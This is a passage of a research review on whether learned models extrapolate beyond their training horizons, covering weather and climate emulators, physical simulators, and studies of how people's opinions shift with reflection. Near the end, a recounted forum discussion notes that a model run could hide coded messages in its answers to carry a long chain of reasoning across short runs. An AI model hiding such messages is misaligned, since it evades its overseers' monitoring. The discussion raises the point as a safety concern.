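The models that Henn and colleagues compared couldn't use carbon dioxide as an input. The models were trained on weather up to 2014 and then simulated 1978 to 2024 from observed ocean temperatures and sea ice. In the record, land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. Baxter and colleagues report that 90% of the emulator runs fell between a cooling of 0.28 °C and a warming of 1.18 °C, while the range for physics-based models was a warming of 0.63 to 1.06 °C.

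Henn and colleagues also ran the models with oceans 2 °C and 4 °C warmer than observed. NeuralGCM and DLESyM responded much like a physics-based model, with extra warming over land. The ArchesWeather models warmed, but without the extra warming over land. Three others, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, implausibly made the land cooler. Accumulated rollout errors can't explain cBottle's result, because it generates each state from the ocean temperatures instead of from its previous output. The unfamiliar ocean temperatures are a more likely cause. NeuralGCM may have succeeded partly because it uses physics equations for large-scale air movements and a neural network for the rest.

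Changes to training may also help. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) hid some of the variables during training and removed global averages from the data. Together, these changes improved an emulator's results in climates outside its training data.

### Weather more extreme than any in training

Learned models also have to forecast events stronger than those in their records. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) tested this by removing Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of the model FourCastNet. The model then couldn't forecast Category 5 cyclones accurately. When the researchers removed the Category 3 to 5 cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with Category 5 cyclones everywhere, including in that basin, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins rather than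 from weaker storms.

The Dubai storm shows the same pattern. Its 60 mm of rain was almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data, yet the models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they capped the rain from those storms at 30 mm but left the data for Dubai unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

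One model, StormGen, seems to have gone beyond its training range. It produced many storms in a range of extreme events that its developers had withheld from training (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). However, generating plausible storms is a different task from forecasting a particular one.

Researchers disagree about how well learned models forecast record-breaking weather in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on local heat, cold and wind records, including more than 160,000 heat records from 2020. The learned models did worse than the European Centre's main physics-based forecast at almost all forecast lengths. They underestimated the records, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the new record passed the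 old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

But even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose that temperature differences from normal are the sum of two equally variable parts that follow bell curves, and only one part is predictable. On days that turn out 10 °C above normal, the predictable part averages 5 °C, so the best forecast of the average is 5 °C too low. On days 14 °C above normal, it is 7 °C too low. The learned models in Zhang and colleagues' test forecast an average, while the physics-based model simulates one possible outcome. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond the record* and argue that a fairer test is whether an ensemble gives record-breaking weather a realistic probability.

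*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length, even for records broken by large margins. For wind records, their advantage shrank as the margin grew. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the learned model WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but the learned models still had better overall scores.

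These results are strong evidence against a fixed cap at local records. They are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record for one place and month may be ordinary elsewhere, so a model could have learned about it from other regions. The cyclone experiment was a harder test because it removed every strong cyclone from the training data, and the model failed it.

### Systems with several resting states

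Some systems can settle in more than one state, and a record may show only one of them. Suppose a quantity u changes at the rate 2(u − u³). It settles at 1 if it starts above 0, and at −1 if it starts below 0. This rate is part of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how metals in an alloy separate. Bao and colleagues used the equation in their main experiment.

If all the training examples start close to 1, a model could learn the simpler rate −4(u − 1), which is almost the same as the true rate there. At 0.95, for example, the true rate is about 0.185 and the model's is 0.2. Every forecast that starts near 1 would reach the right endpoint, however long it ran. But from −0.5, the true process goes to −1, while the model's forecast crosses zero and settles at 1. More examples near 1 would show that the rate isn't exactly a straight line, but they can't show what happens below 0 without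 some assumption about the form of the equation. If the right form were built into the model, accurate data near 1 could be enough to predict the resting state at −1.

The stability that Massy and colleagues guarantee would be a mistake here, because their network approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting state, while the endpoint of this process depends on where it starts. If small random disturbances occasionally push u across zero, the process does have a single long-run distribution, with one peak near each resting state. But the crossings might be so rare that a long record contains none, in which case the record doesn't show how often they happen.

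A learned simulator might also settle in states that the real system doesn't have. Baxter and colleagues found sudden, large jumps in land temperature in the ArchesWeather runs. The jumps began in the upper atmosphere at random times between 1981 and 1994, and the record contains none like them. A model that predicts the final state directly would avoid errors of this kind, but it would still have no information about a resting state missing from its training data.

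## Predicting the final physical state directly

Direct prediction avoids the errors that build up in a rollout, but the model has to learn the combined effect of all the steps, usually from examples of where similar processes ended. Physical systems that come to rest are the closest tested parallel to a person's settled opinion. Direct prediction works much better than a rollout in some physical tasks and far worse in others.

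### Relaxing a catalyst

Chemists who search for new catalysts need to know how strongly a molecule binds to a surface. They start with a rough guess at where the atoms sit and use quantum mechanics to calculate the force on each one. They then move the atoms a little in the direction of the forces, and repeat both steps until the forces are close to zero. This is called relaxation, and the energy of the final arrangement is the relaxed energy.

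A neural network can predict the relaxed energy directly from the starting arrangement of atoms, or it can learn to predict the forces, move the atoms step by step, and give the energy at the end. *The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges* (2020) supplies training data for both approaches. It provides 460,328 completed relaxations for direct prediction but 133.9 million arrangements for learning forces, because the intermediate arrangements also count as examples.

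*Towards Training Billion Parameter Graph Neural Networks for Atomic Simulations* (2022) reports that step-by-step relaxation is typically more accurate than direct prediction but about a hundred times slower. Its larger training set probably explains part of the advantage. *Spherical Channels for Modeling Atomic Interactions* (2022) also attributes the advantage to the direct model's input, which is only a rough first guess at the atoms' arrangement and so lacks the exact distances and angles between them. A step-by-step model gets a more realistic arrangement with every step. Its small errors also tend to shrink, because the forces keep pulling the atoms towards a resting place.

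*Open Challenges in Developing Generalizable Large Scale Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that the gap between the two approaches is smaller for the relaxed energy than for the positions of the atoms. The energy is a single number, while the positions take three numbers per atom. Similarly, it may be easier to predict the probability a person will finally assign to a statement than to predict all their reasons for it.

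Direct prediction of the positions has since improved. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-order tensor neural network for iteration-free structure relaxation*, trained a network, HotRelax, on pairs of unrelaxed and relaxed crystals. It needs no data on forces, which most public databases leave out. The network separately predicts how the atoms move within the crystal's repeating cell and how the cell changes shape. On 2,858 manganese oxides not in the training data, its errors in atomic positions were about 8% smaller than those of the best earlier direct model.

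These tests involve some extrapolation. The Open Catalyst tests, for example, include molecules and combinations of elements that never appear in training. But the models learned from complete relaxations, so their success doesn't show that they could predict the end of a process longer than any seen in training.

### Predicting the resting state first

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Future*, use direct prediction for moving objects. Their system, ReStep, is designed for objects that lose energy and come to rest, such as falling blocks or toppling dominoes. It represents each object as a cloud of particles and works in two stages:

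- One network takes the starting positions and properties such as speed and friction, and produces a range of possible final states. ReStep picks one at random.
- A second network receives the start and the chosen end, and generates all the motion in between at once.

The table compares ReStep with several other models on simulated scenes, using the average squared error in the particles' positions after 100 steps. The other models include SGNN, a rollout model, and LatentFlow, which generates the motion without first predicting where it ends.

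| Scene | SGNN (rollout) | LatentFlow | ReStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects | 1.365 | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| Objects in a container | 0.310 | 0.454 | 0.163 |
| Dropped objects | 0.091 | No result | 0.019 |
| Dominoes | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Rolling objects | 0.616 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

ReStep had the lowest error in every scene, but predicting the end first doesn't account for all of its advantage over the rollout. For rolling objects, LatentFlow already removed most of the rollout's error. On a simpler set of falling blocks, removing ReStep's endpoint predictor increased the error late in the motion.

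A wrong endpoint makes the rest of the forecast less accurate. For rolling objects, the error after 100 steps was 0.021 when the researchers supplied the true endpoint, 0.075 with ReStep's predicted endpoint, and 0.480 with a false endpoint made by adding random noise to the starting state. ReStep was also somewhat overconfident about where dominoes would come to rest. Its 50% regions, which should have contained the true final state half the time, did so only 34% of the time, although its 90% regions were about right, at 88%.

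ReStep learned from complete motions, so these results aren't evidence of extrapolation to longer processes. The paper does test ReStep on domino sequences twice the usual length, where the average error rose from 0.0035 to 0.0055, but the researchers made these sequences by adding in-between frames to existing recordings. The dominoes fell in the same way and came to rest in the same places, so the longer sequences contained no new events.

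### One jump or many small steps

Billiards gave the opposite result. Baumann, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time*, trained three versions of a model to predict where billiard balls would be after half a second. They measured the error of the best of five forecasts:

| Length of each step | Number of steps | Error in final position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 50 | 0.00141 |
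| 0.05 seconds | 10 | 0.00999 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 0.02823 |

The single jump was about 20 times less accurate than 50 small steps. The researchers also used several models to choose shots that would bring a ball to a given spot. The small-step model succeeded 78% of the time, close to the 84% with a perfect simulator. A different model that jumped straight to the end succeeded 4% of the time, even though it could try about 27 times as many shots per minute. Baumann and colleagues accept that a large enough network could in theory make the whole prediction in one jump, but they consider small steps far more practical.

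A ball bouncing between two walls shows why predicting far ahead in one step can be hard to learn. Suppose the walls are one metre apart, and the ball starts at the left wall with a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second and never slows down. After a tenth of a second, it hasn't bounced yet, so its position is its speed times 0.1. After one second, it may have bounced up to nine times. A ball with a speed of 2.9 metres per second is then 0.9 metres from the left wall, one with a speed of 3 is at the right wall, and one with a speed of 3.1 is again 0.9 metres from the left wall. The graph of position against speed zigzags through ten straight pieces after one second and a hundred after ten seconds. A direct model has to learn all the pieces, but a small-step model only has to learn how the ball moves and what happens at a wall.

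If the ball instead rolls around in a bowl until friction stops it, it ends up at the bottom whatever its speed. The direct prediction is then the same every time, however complicated the path. ReStep's scenes lie between these two cases, because the objects come to rest but collisions along the way affect where they stop. Its predicted endpoints had an average squared error of about 0.31 for colliding objects, compared with 0.01 for dominoes.

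Predicting the endpoint directly is easier if the process settles, but the difficulty depends more on how much of the path still affects the endpoint. Settling also helps a rollout, unless an early mistake makes an object come to rest in the wrong place, because nothing afterwards moves it back.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, express the trade-off as two limits on the error. Suppose a one-step model is wrong by at most ε at each step, and one step of the true process multiplies any difference between two states by at most L. After K steps, the rollout's error is at most:

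ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

The error of a direct model is at most δ_K, the largest error it makes when predicting K steps ahead. As in the earlier table of rollout errors, an ε of 0.01 limits the rollout error after 50 steps to about 12 if L is 1.1, and about 0.1 if L is 0.9. A direct model with an error of at most 0.5 would therefore have a better guarantee than the rollout if L is 1.1, but a worse one if L is 0.9. However, the formula doesn't give the size of δ_K, which could be anything if K is beyond the training horizon.

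### Beyond the training horizon

Li and colleagues also tested a direct model on longer processes. Their model, DPWM, takes the current state of a simulated robot and the full list of its upcoming actions, and predicts the state after the last one. They trained it on lists of up to 100 actions. The table compares its average squared error with that of MoSim, a one-step model with some physics built in, when a trained controller mostly chose the actions.

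| Robot | DPWM, 100 steps | MoSim, 100 steps | DPWM, 200 steps | MoSim, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.45 | 11.0 | 1.38 | Broke down |
| Humanoid | 5.8 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 20.4 |
| Hopper | 0.27 | 30.3 | 2.7 | Broke down |
| Walker | 3.7 | 33.8 | 18.9 | Broke down |

DPWM was still more accurate at twice its training horizon, but its error there was about ten times as large as at 100 steps for the hopper and about five times as large for the walker. The rollout wasn't always worse, since MoSim had the lower error at 200 steps (0.32 compared with 0.51) when the cheetah's actions were random.

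Training on longer processes mattered more than the type of network. In a separate comparison on the cheetah and the humanoid, a version trained on up to 50 steps became much less accurate soon after step 50, while the version trained on up to 100 remained stable up to 200. Li and colleagues also took a recurrent model originally trained on at most three steps and retrained it on up to 100. Its error on the humanoid at 200 steps fell from 0.89 to 0.35, close to DPWM's 0.32, but its error one step ahead rose from 0.14 to 0.34.

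On the video game Pong, DPWM's error per pixel was about the same at 400 steps as at 100. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ball covers so little of the screen that a model could put it in the wrong place and still have a low average error.

Which shorter horizons the training includes also matters. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) first tested a model that predicts 25 actions ahead in five jumps of five. A planner using it succeeded on 85.8% of attempts at four simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place. When they trained the same kind of model to cover all 25 actions in one jump, success fell to 71.0%. They then built a new model that predicts the states after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 actions, each directly from the start, and success rose to 90.5%. When they trained the new model without the intermediate targets, success was 84.5%.

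This suggests that direct predictors of long reflection should also learn from people's views at several earlier times, where records exist. But all of these robot models receive the future actions as input, and nobody can give a forecaster a list of the arguments and experiences a person will encounter over the next three years.

### Comparing one long jump with two shorter ones

A user who doesn't know the true endpoint can still check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks to predict a system's state at several horizons, up to 64 steps ahead. To check a 64-step forecast, they compare it with the result of predicting 32 steps ahead and then another 32 from there. The real system would reach the same state either way, so any difference means that the network has made an error somewhere.

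For example, suppose a quantity starts at 80 and halves every 32 steps. The network predicts the value after 64 steps. In one jump, it predicts 26. In two jumps of 32 steps, it predicts 41 and then 21. The user can see that the two final predictions differ by 5, a sign of error, without knowing that the right answer is 20.

Lakshmanan and Chopra tested this step-doubling check on a chemical reaction with moving fronts, a gas with shock waves, and a bouncing ball. They classed the worst quarter of forecasts as bad and measured how often a bad forecast showed more disagreement than one of the others. Up to 64 steps, the median score was 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used exact calculations in place of the quarter of 64-step forecasts with the most disagreement, the average error fell by between 43% and 52%, compared with 25% for a quarter chosen at random.

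The check continued to work somewhat beyond the training horizon. For the chemical reaction, it scored 81% to 97% up to 128 steps and 71% to 86% at 160. For the gas, it scored 96% to 100% up to 96 steps, the longest tested. A high score doesn't mean the forecasts were accurate. The errors for the gas grew quickly beyond 64 steps, which made the worst forecasts easier to identify.

Up to 128 steps, each half is at most 64 steps long, so the check compares an extrapolated jump with two jumps of lengths seen in training. At 160 steps, each half is 80 steps long, so the network is extrapolating in both forecasts, which may explain the drop. The same problem would arise in forecasting three years of thought, because each half would last 18 months, far longer than the ten-minute records.

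Repeating jumps of a length seen in training may be a better way to predict far ahead. When the researchers chained eight 64-step jumps to predict 512 steps ahead, the typical error rose from 0.06 to 0.15 for the chemical reaction and from 0.18 to 0.32 for the ball. A rollout with large steps like this one has fewer chances to accumulate errors than one with small steps.

Step-doubling can't reveal an error that affects both forecasts in the same way. A network that always predicts no change passes perfectly, and Lakshmanan and Chopra found that networks trained only for self-consistency learned to do this. A network that has learned a plausible but wrong rule can pass too. If it has learned a growth factor of 1.11 per step instead of 1.1, as in an earlier example, it gives the same wrong answer in one jump of 50 steps as in two jumps of 25. If one of a system's resting states is missing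 from a model's training data, both forecasts can also give the same wrong resting state.

In the bouncing ball example, with gravity and bounciness outside the training range, the check scored only 44% at 16 steps, which is worse than guessing. This was mainly because the network got the number of bounces wrong, an error that had little to do with the length of its jumps. The check also needs a network trained on several horizons, since one trained only on 64-step jumps can't make a meaningful 32-step forecast.

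A similar check could expose the fixed cutoff in the market-making example. On the slow question, the 50-round predictor starts from a view of 20% and forecasts 44%. If it is then given 44% as the starting view, it forecasts 58%, although a settled view would stay at 44%. But this check works only if each forecast contains all the information required for the next one. A probability of 44% doesn't include the arguments the person has already heard, so a real predictor would have to forecast much more of the person's state of mind than their final answer.

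## How human judgments change with longer reflection

To forecast a person's eventual view, we need some idea of how views change with further thought. Researchers have mostly measured this over minutes of thinking or days of discussion, occasionally with follow-up surveys months later. Many people don't change their minds over these spans, so a forecast that repeats a person's current view is often hard to improve on.

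### Quick and careful judgments

Careful judgments are slow to collect as training data. The research organization Ought explains in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single one can take five hours of thinking and research. Ought and researchers at Oxford University therefore tried to predict careful judgments, using quick ones to help. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment, in which more than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments.

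People had to estimate the answers to some questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. For other questions, they judged whether a claim by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability.

People answered every question three times. On the estimation questions, they gave a fast answer within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For the political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even the slow answers therefore took at most about four minutes for estimates and eight for political claims, and people could stop earlier.

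The researchers then trained five models to predict a given person's slow answer to a given question. Two were standard methods for recommending films, which use similarities between people's past ratings, and two were neural networks designed for the same purpose. The fifth was a regression that used everyone's answers to the question and ignored who was answering.

The table shows each model's average squared error, first with all the slow answers in the training data and then with about 97% of them removed. The last two rows show two other methods for comparison. One was given whether each statement was true or false and predicted the average answer people give to statements of that kind. The other always predicted 50%.

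| Method | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% of slow answers | Political claims, all slow answers | Political claims, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, linear in time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
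| Regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The best model reduced error by 29% on estimates and 10% on political claims, compared with always predicting 50%. Removing most of the slow answers increased its error only moderately, so the quick answers were useful substitutes for them.

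On political claims, knowing the truth would have helped more than any of the models did. But predicting that everyone ends up certain of the correct answer did far worse than always predicting 50%, with errors of 0.216 on estimates and 0.242 on political claims. A forecaster that assumes people will reach the truth can therefore be badly wrong about what they will think after a few minutes.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their own dataset was a poor test, for several reasons:

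- The fast and slow answers were too similar.
- Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise. The best two-thirds of participants might all have been equally skilled.
- There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the models to learn much from the wording.

The experiment also didn't test extrapolation to longer thought, because all the models had some slow answers in their training data and the test used the same time limits. Researchers could test this with the same data by training only on the first two answers and predicting the third, but this would extend the thinking time by a factor of only three or four.

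### How often people change their minds

An earlier pilot study measured how often people's probabilities crossed 50% with more time to think. For political claims, Evans reports in *Predicting Slow Judgment* that 12% of answers crossed 50% between the 20-second and one-minute limits, 11% between one and three minutes, and 5% between three and nine minutes. The figures for estimation questions were similar.

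These rates are compatible with very different long-run behaviour. Each time limit was three times the previous one, and getting from nine minutes to three years takes about 11 more triplings. If 5% of answers changed sides at every tripling, there would be about 55 further changes per 100 answers, compared with about five if the rate halved each time. The low rate in the last period may also partly reflect a lack of effort, because most participants stopped well before the time limit.

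More time made people somewhat more accurate and much more confident. On political claims, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to rise.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and language models discussing a topic together were also more likely to keep their positions from the twenty-first turn onwards, although some still changed. This could mean that their views had converged, or just that they had run out of new arguments.

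### Days of discussion and the months afterwards

Deliberative polls provide evidence about longer periods of reflection. Organizers survey a representative group of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. In the America in One Room poll, 523 registered US voters met for a long weekend in September 2019.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) reports that, after deliberation, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Some changes within a party were as large as 40 percentage points, while a control group of 844 voters barely changed. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy.

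Ten months later, participants' views had moved much of the way back to where they started. Some differences remained, but the lasting effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. The education site PolicyEd reports that participants' feelings towards the other party had also mostly returned to what they were before.

A forecaster trained only on data from the weekend would probably have missed this reversal. But the reversal doesn't show what participants would have concluded if they had kept deliberating, because they spent the next ten months living their ordinary lives. Fishkin and colleagues point out that memories fade and that people go back to their usual social circles and news sources.

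A year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. If they are right, a discussion can have a lasting effect on how people vote even when its effect on their policy views fades, and a forecaster that tracked only policy views would miss it.

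### Whether discussion brings views together

Discussion doesn't reliably make people agree. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, one about virtual worlds and one about generative AI. After the discussions, opinions were more spread out on 28 of 71 questions in the first poll and 4 of 44 in the second, and closer together on the rest. They also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about as many papers reported that polarization increased as reported that it decreased.

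The control groups answered the same surveys twice without any discussion, and the spread of their answers grew on only three of the 115 questions. Answering again therefore usually brought opinions slightly closer together, so a study without a control group could wrongly attribute the change to discussion.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how well people kept their relative positions. On a typical question in the first poll, the participant who gave the higher answer of a random pair before the discussion also did so afterwards about 62% of the time. If the second answers were unrelated to the first, this figure would be 50%. It was 65% in the control group, so most of the reordering happened even without discussion. No forecaster could predict the random part of these changes, however good its model of how people reason.

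A smaller experiment separated individual reflection from group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants prepared for a discussion by reflecting with the help of an AI system. Their opinions changed about as much from start to finish as other participants' did. Discussion narrowed the range of opinion within groups regardless of how participants had prepared, but the narrowing was strongest after AI-guided reflection.

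The endpoint may also depend on which arguments a person happens to hear. In a third deliberative poll, Goyal and colleagues compared what 116 small groups said with how their opinions changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, groups whose statements supported a proposal on average moved about 1.6 points further towards it than groups whose statements were neutral. Even members who said nothing about the proposal moved about 1.2 points further. The researchers couldn't establish that the statements caused the changes. If the statements did, the same person could reach different conclusions in different groups.

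The order of the questions can also affect judgments, even among experts. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that professional philosophers gave different answers to moral puzzles, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, depending on which version they read first. The philosophers were as susceptible as other academics, and neither expertise on the issue nor a pause to consider other versions of the case reduced the effect. The pause was short, so longer reflection might still remove the effect. If it doesn't, a person's reflection has no single endpoint to predict, because the endpoint depends on the order of the questions.

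### Predicting a person's answers

Language models can predict many of a person's survey answers from other information about them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who built simulated people from long interviews. They divided the simulations' accuracy by how consistently those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On a general social survey, this ratio was 0.83 for simulations given the interviews, 0.86 for those given the interviews and other survey answers, and 0.74 for those given only demographic information.

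A ratio below 1 means the simulation did worse than a forecast of no change, which repeats each person's earlier answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that another group of simulated people was 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of people's own consistency, which implies that the people were about 82% consistent, ten percentage points better than the simulations. The simulations had the harder task, because they had to predict answers they hadn't seen. But these tests don't show that a model can predict how someone's answers will change. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes a similar point about Park and colleagues' results, which come from questionnaires and tasks and don't follow people over time.

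In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch survey that follows the same people for years. They gave language models information about each person from before 2023 and asked them to predict the person's answers from 2023 onwards. On the survey's regular questions, the best model gave exactly the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model with no personal information.

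The models received each person's answers to one-off surveys, but not their earlier answers to the regular questions. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can infer one opinion from others, not whether it can predict who will change their mind.

### Predicting changes of mind

The best simple forecast for a short experiment is often that nobody will change. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the opinions of the control group, who didn't talk to a language model, correlated at 0.94 between the start and end. Answers were much less stable in Goyal and colleagues' control groups, perhaps because few people have firm views about the rules for virtual worlds.

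In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict changes in individual people's views. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six language models received each person's first answer, some personal details and the same comments, and had to predict the second answer.

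The models' predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. They predicted changes too often, but people who did change their views tended to move further than predicted. The models' rankings of how convincing a person would find each comment were essentially unrelated to that person's own rankings.

A forecast of no change would have an average error equal to the average size of people's actual changes. Because the models overestimated how often people change, it is important to test whether their average error is lower than that.

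Reddit also has examples of people saying explicitly that a reply changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) paired 3,016 such replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight language models played the role of the person who wrote the post and judged, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their view. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, whereas always answering "no change" would be right 50% of the time.

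The models agreed with one another more than with the people who wrote the posts. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new.

Training a language model on records of real discussions can help it simulate how people's opinions change. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four people who discussed a controversial topic in three rounds and privately rated their opinions before and after. Among the human groups used for testing, the spread of private opinions (the standard deviation on a six-point scale) fell by an average of 0.10. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B played all four people, the spread fell by 0.34. After the model was trained on discussions by other groups, it fell by 0.06. The training also helped with topics the model hadn't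 seen.

Even the trained model did worse when it continued from its own simulated discussion than when it received the real discussion so far. This is the usual problem with a rollout, and it appeared within three rounds. Pohl and colleagues expect a similar problem, which they call simulation drift, in long simulations of online debate. Their models were much worse at predicting people's second answers when they also had to predict the first ones, and every round of a long simulation starts from a prediction.

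None of these studies trained a model on short deliberations and tested it on longer ones. Chuang and colleagues trained on real discussions, but their training and test discussions were equally long. So the results show how well models predict short deliberations, but not how quickly their accuracy would fall as deliberation continued.

### Simulating a real deliberative poll

A Korean study compared simulated deliberation with a much longer real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the government should resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who chose a side, the share in favor of resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a final three-day session.

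In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six language models to simulate the panel. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. After the debates, support for resuming was between 31% and 49%, so every model got the majority wrong. A forecast that the final session would change nothing would have been wrong by only 0.1 percentage points.

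When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, so their failure wasn't due to missing knowledge. Giving the plant a fictional name also made little difference or made the results worse.

The simulation left out much of the real session, including expert presentations and moderators. The researchers also had only overall percentages for the later surveys, so they couldn't tell how many people had switched sides and cancelled each other out. Still, the simulated opinions moved by up to 18 percentage points in the final stage, while the real total hardly moved.

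### Where models end up without people

A model that predicted three years of reflection by simulating it would have to reason for a very long time without human input. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, at least 90% of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with spiritual language, Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it hadn't trained the model to behave this way.

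Within 50 turns, the pattern also appeared in about 13% of test conversations in which the model had a specific task or role. These conversations resemble rollouts that settle into a resting state, but that state seems to come from the model's training and not from the question that started the conversation.

Jang and colleagues found something similar in simulated policy debates. They started some groups with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other, and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions they could test this way, all three kinds of group ended with roughly the same views. On five of the seven, the real Korean public's views lay outside the range of these endpoints.

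In five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place even when the simulated citizens could not see what the others had written, so their arguments with each other were mostly not responsible for the outcome. Path independence helps looped networks, but here the insensitivity to the starting point removed information about what people originally thought.

The instructions also strongly affect how far simulated opinions move. About half of the simulated citizens changed sides when nothing in the conversation reminded them of their starting position, but far fewer did when they restated it in one line. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated groups seldom changed their initial preferences in any important way, and mostly used the discussion to justify them. A developer could therefore make simulated people look more or less stubborn by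 changing the prompt, and would need records of real deliberations of similar length to know which prompt gave the right result.

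## The case for extrapolating from short reflection to long

Nobody has records of people deliberating for three years, so the case for forecasting such deliberation has to depend on an argument about what can be learned from short records. A 2019 discussion on an online forum for AI alignment researchers contains that argument and the main objection to it.

### A model with a setting for thinking time

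The questioner imagined a model that takes any question and gives the answer an average person might reach after ten minutes of thought. The user can raise the thinking time without limit, for example to 1,000 days, and the computing time grows in proportion. The questioner asked whether a 1,000-day run would be any more dangerous than many ten-minute runs.

A respondent explained that the ten-minute limit is usually meant to save money, because a billion ten-minute examples are much easier to collect than a billion 1,000-day ones. Safety depends more on training each run to answer only the question it is asked. Otherwise, a run could hide coded messages in its answer, letting a long train of thought continue across many short runs.

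The scenario itself was also in doubt, because a chain of people who think for ten minutes each may behave very differently from one person who thinks for 1,000 days. If so, a developer probably can't turn a model of short thought into a model of long thought just by changing a setting.

The questioner then suggested that part of the model might represent the configuration of a brain, which the model repeatedly advances by one step. If ten minutes take 100,000 steps, 1,000 days take about 14 billion (the questioner said 20 billion), and the later steps are the same kind as the earlier ones. Training might well produce such a model, because simulation is sometimes the only way to find out how a complicated physical process ends.

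The reply was that a longer run reaches mental configurations that a ten-minute run never does. The model can stay accurate there only if it has training data from those configurations, or if the brain's dynamics are simple enough to identify from the first 100,000 steps. Multiplication is this simple, because long problems repeat the steps of short ones.

The respondent's example of the opposite case was fitting x³ with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree predicts from training examples with similar inputs. A forest trained on the cubes of the numbers from 0 to 10 can't give an answer above 1,000, so at 20, where the correct answer is 8,000, it is at least 7,000 too low. A method that assumes a cubic formula can find the right one from four exact examples and get the correct answer at 20.

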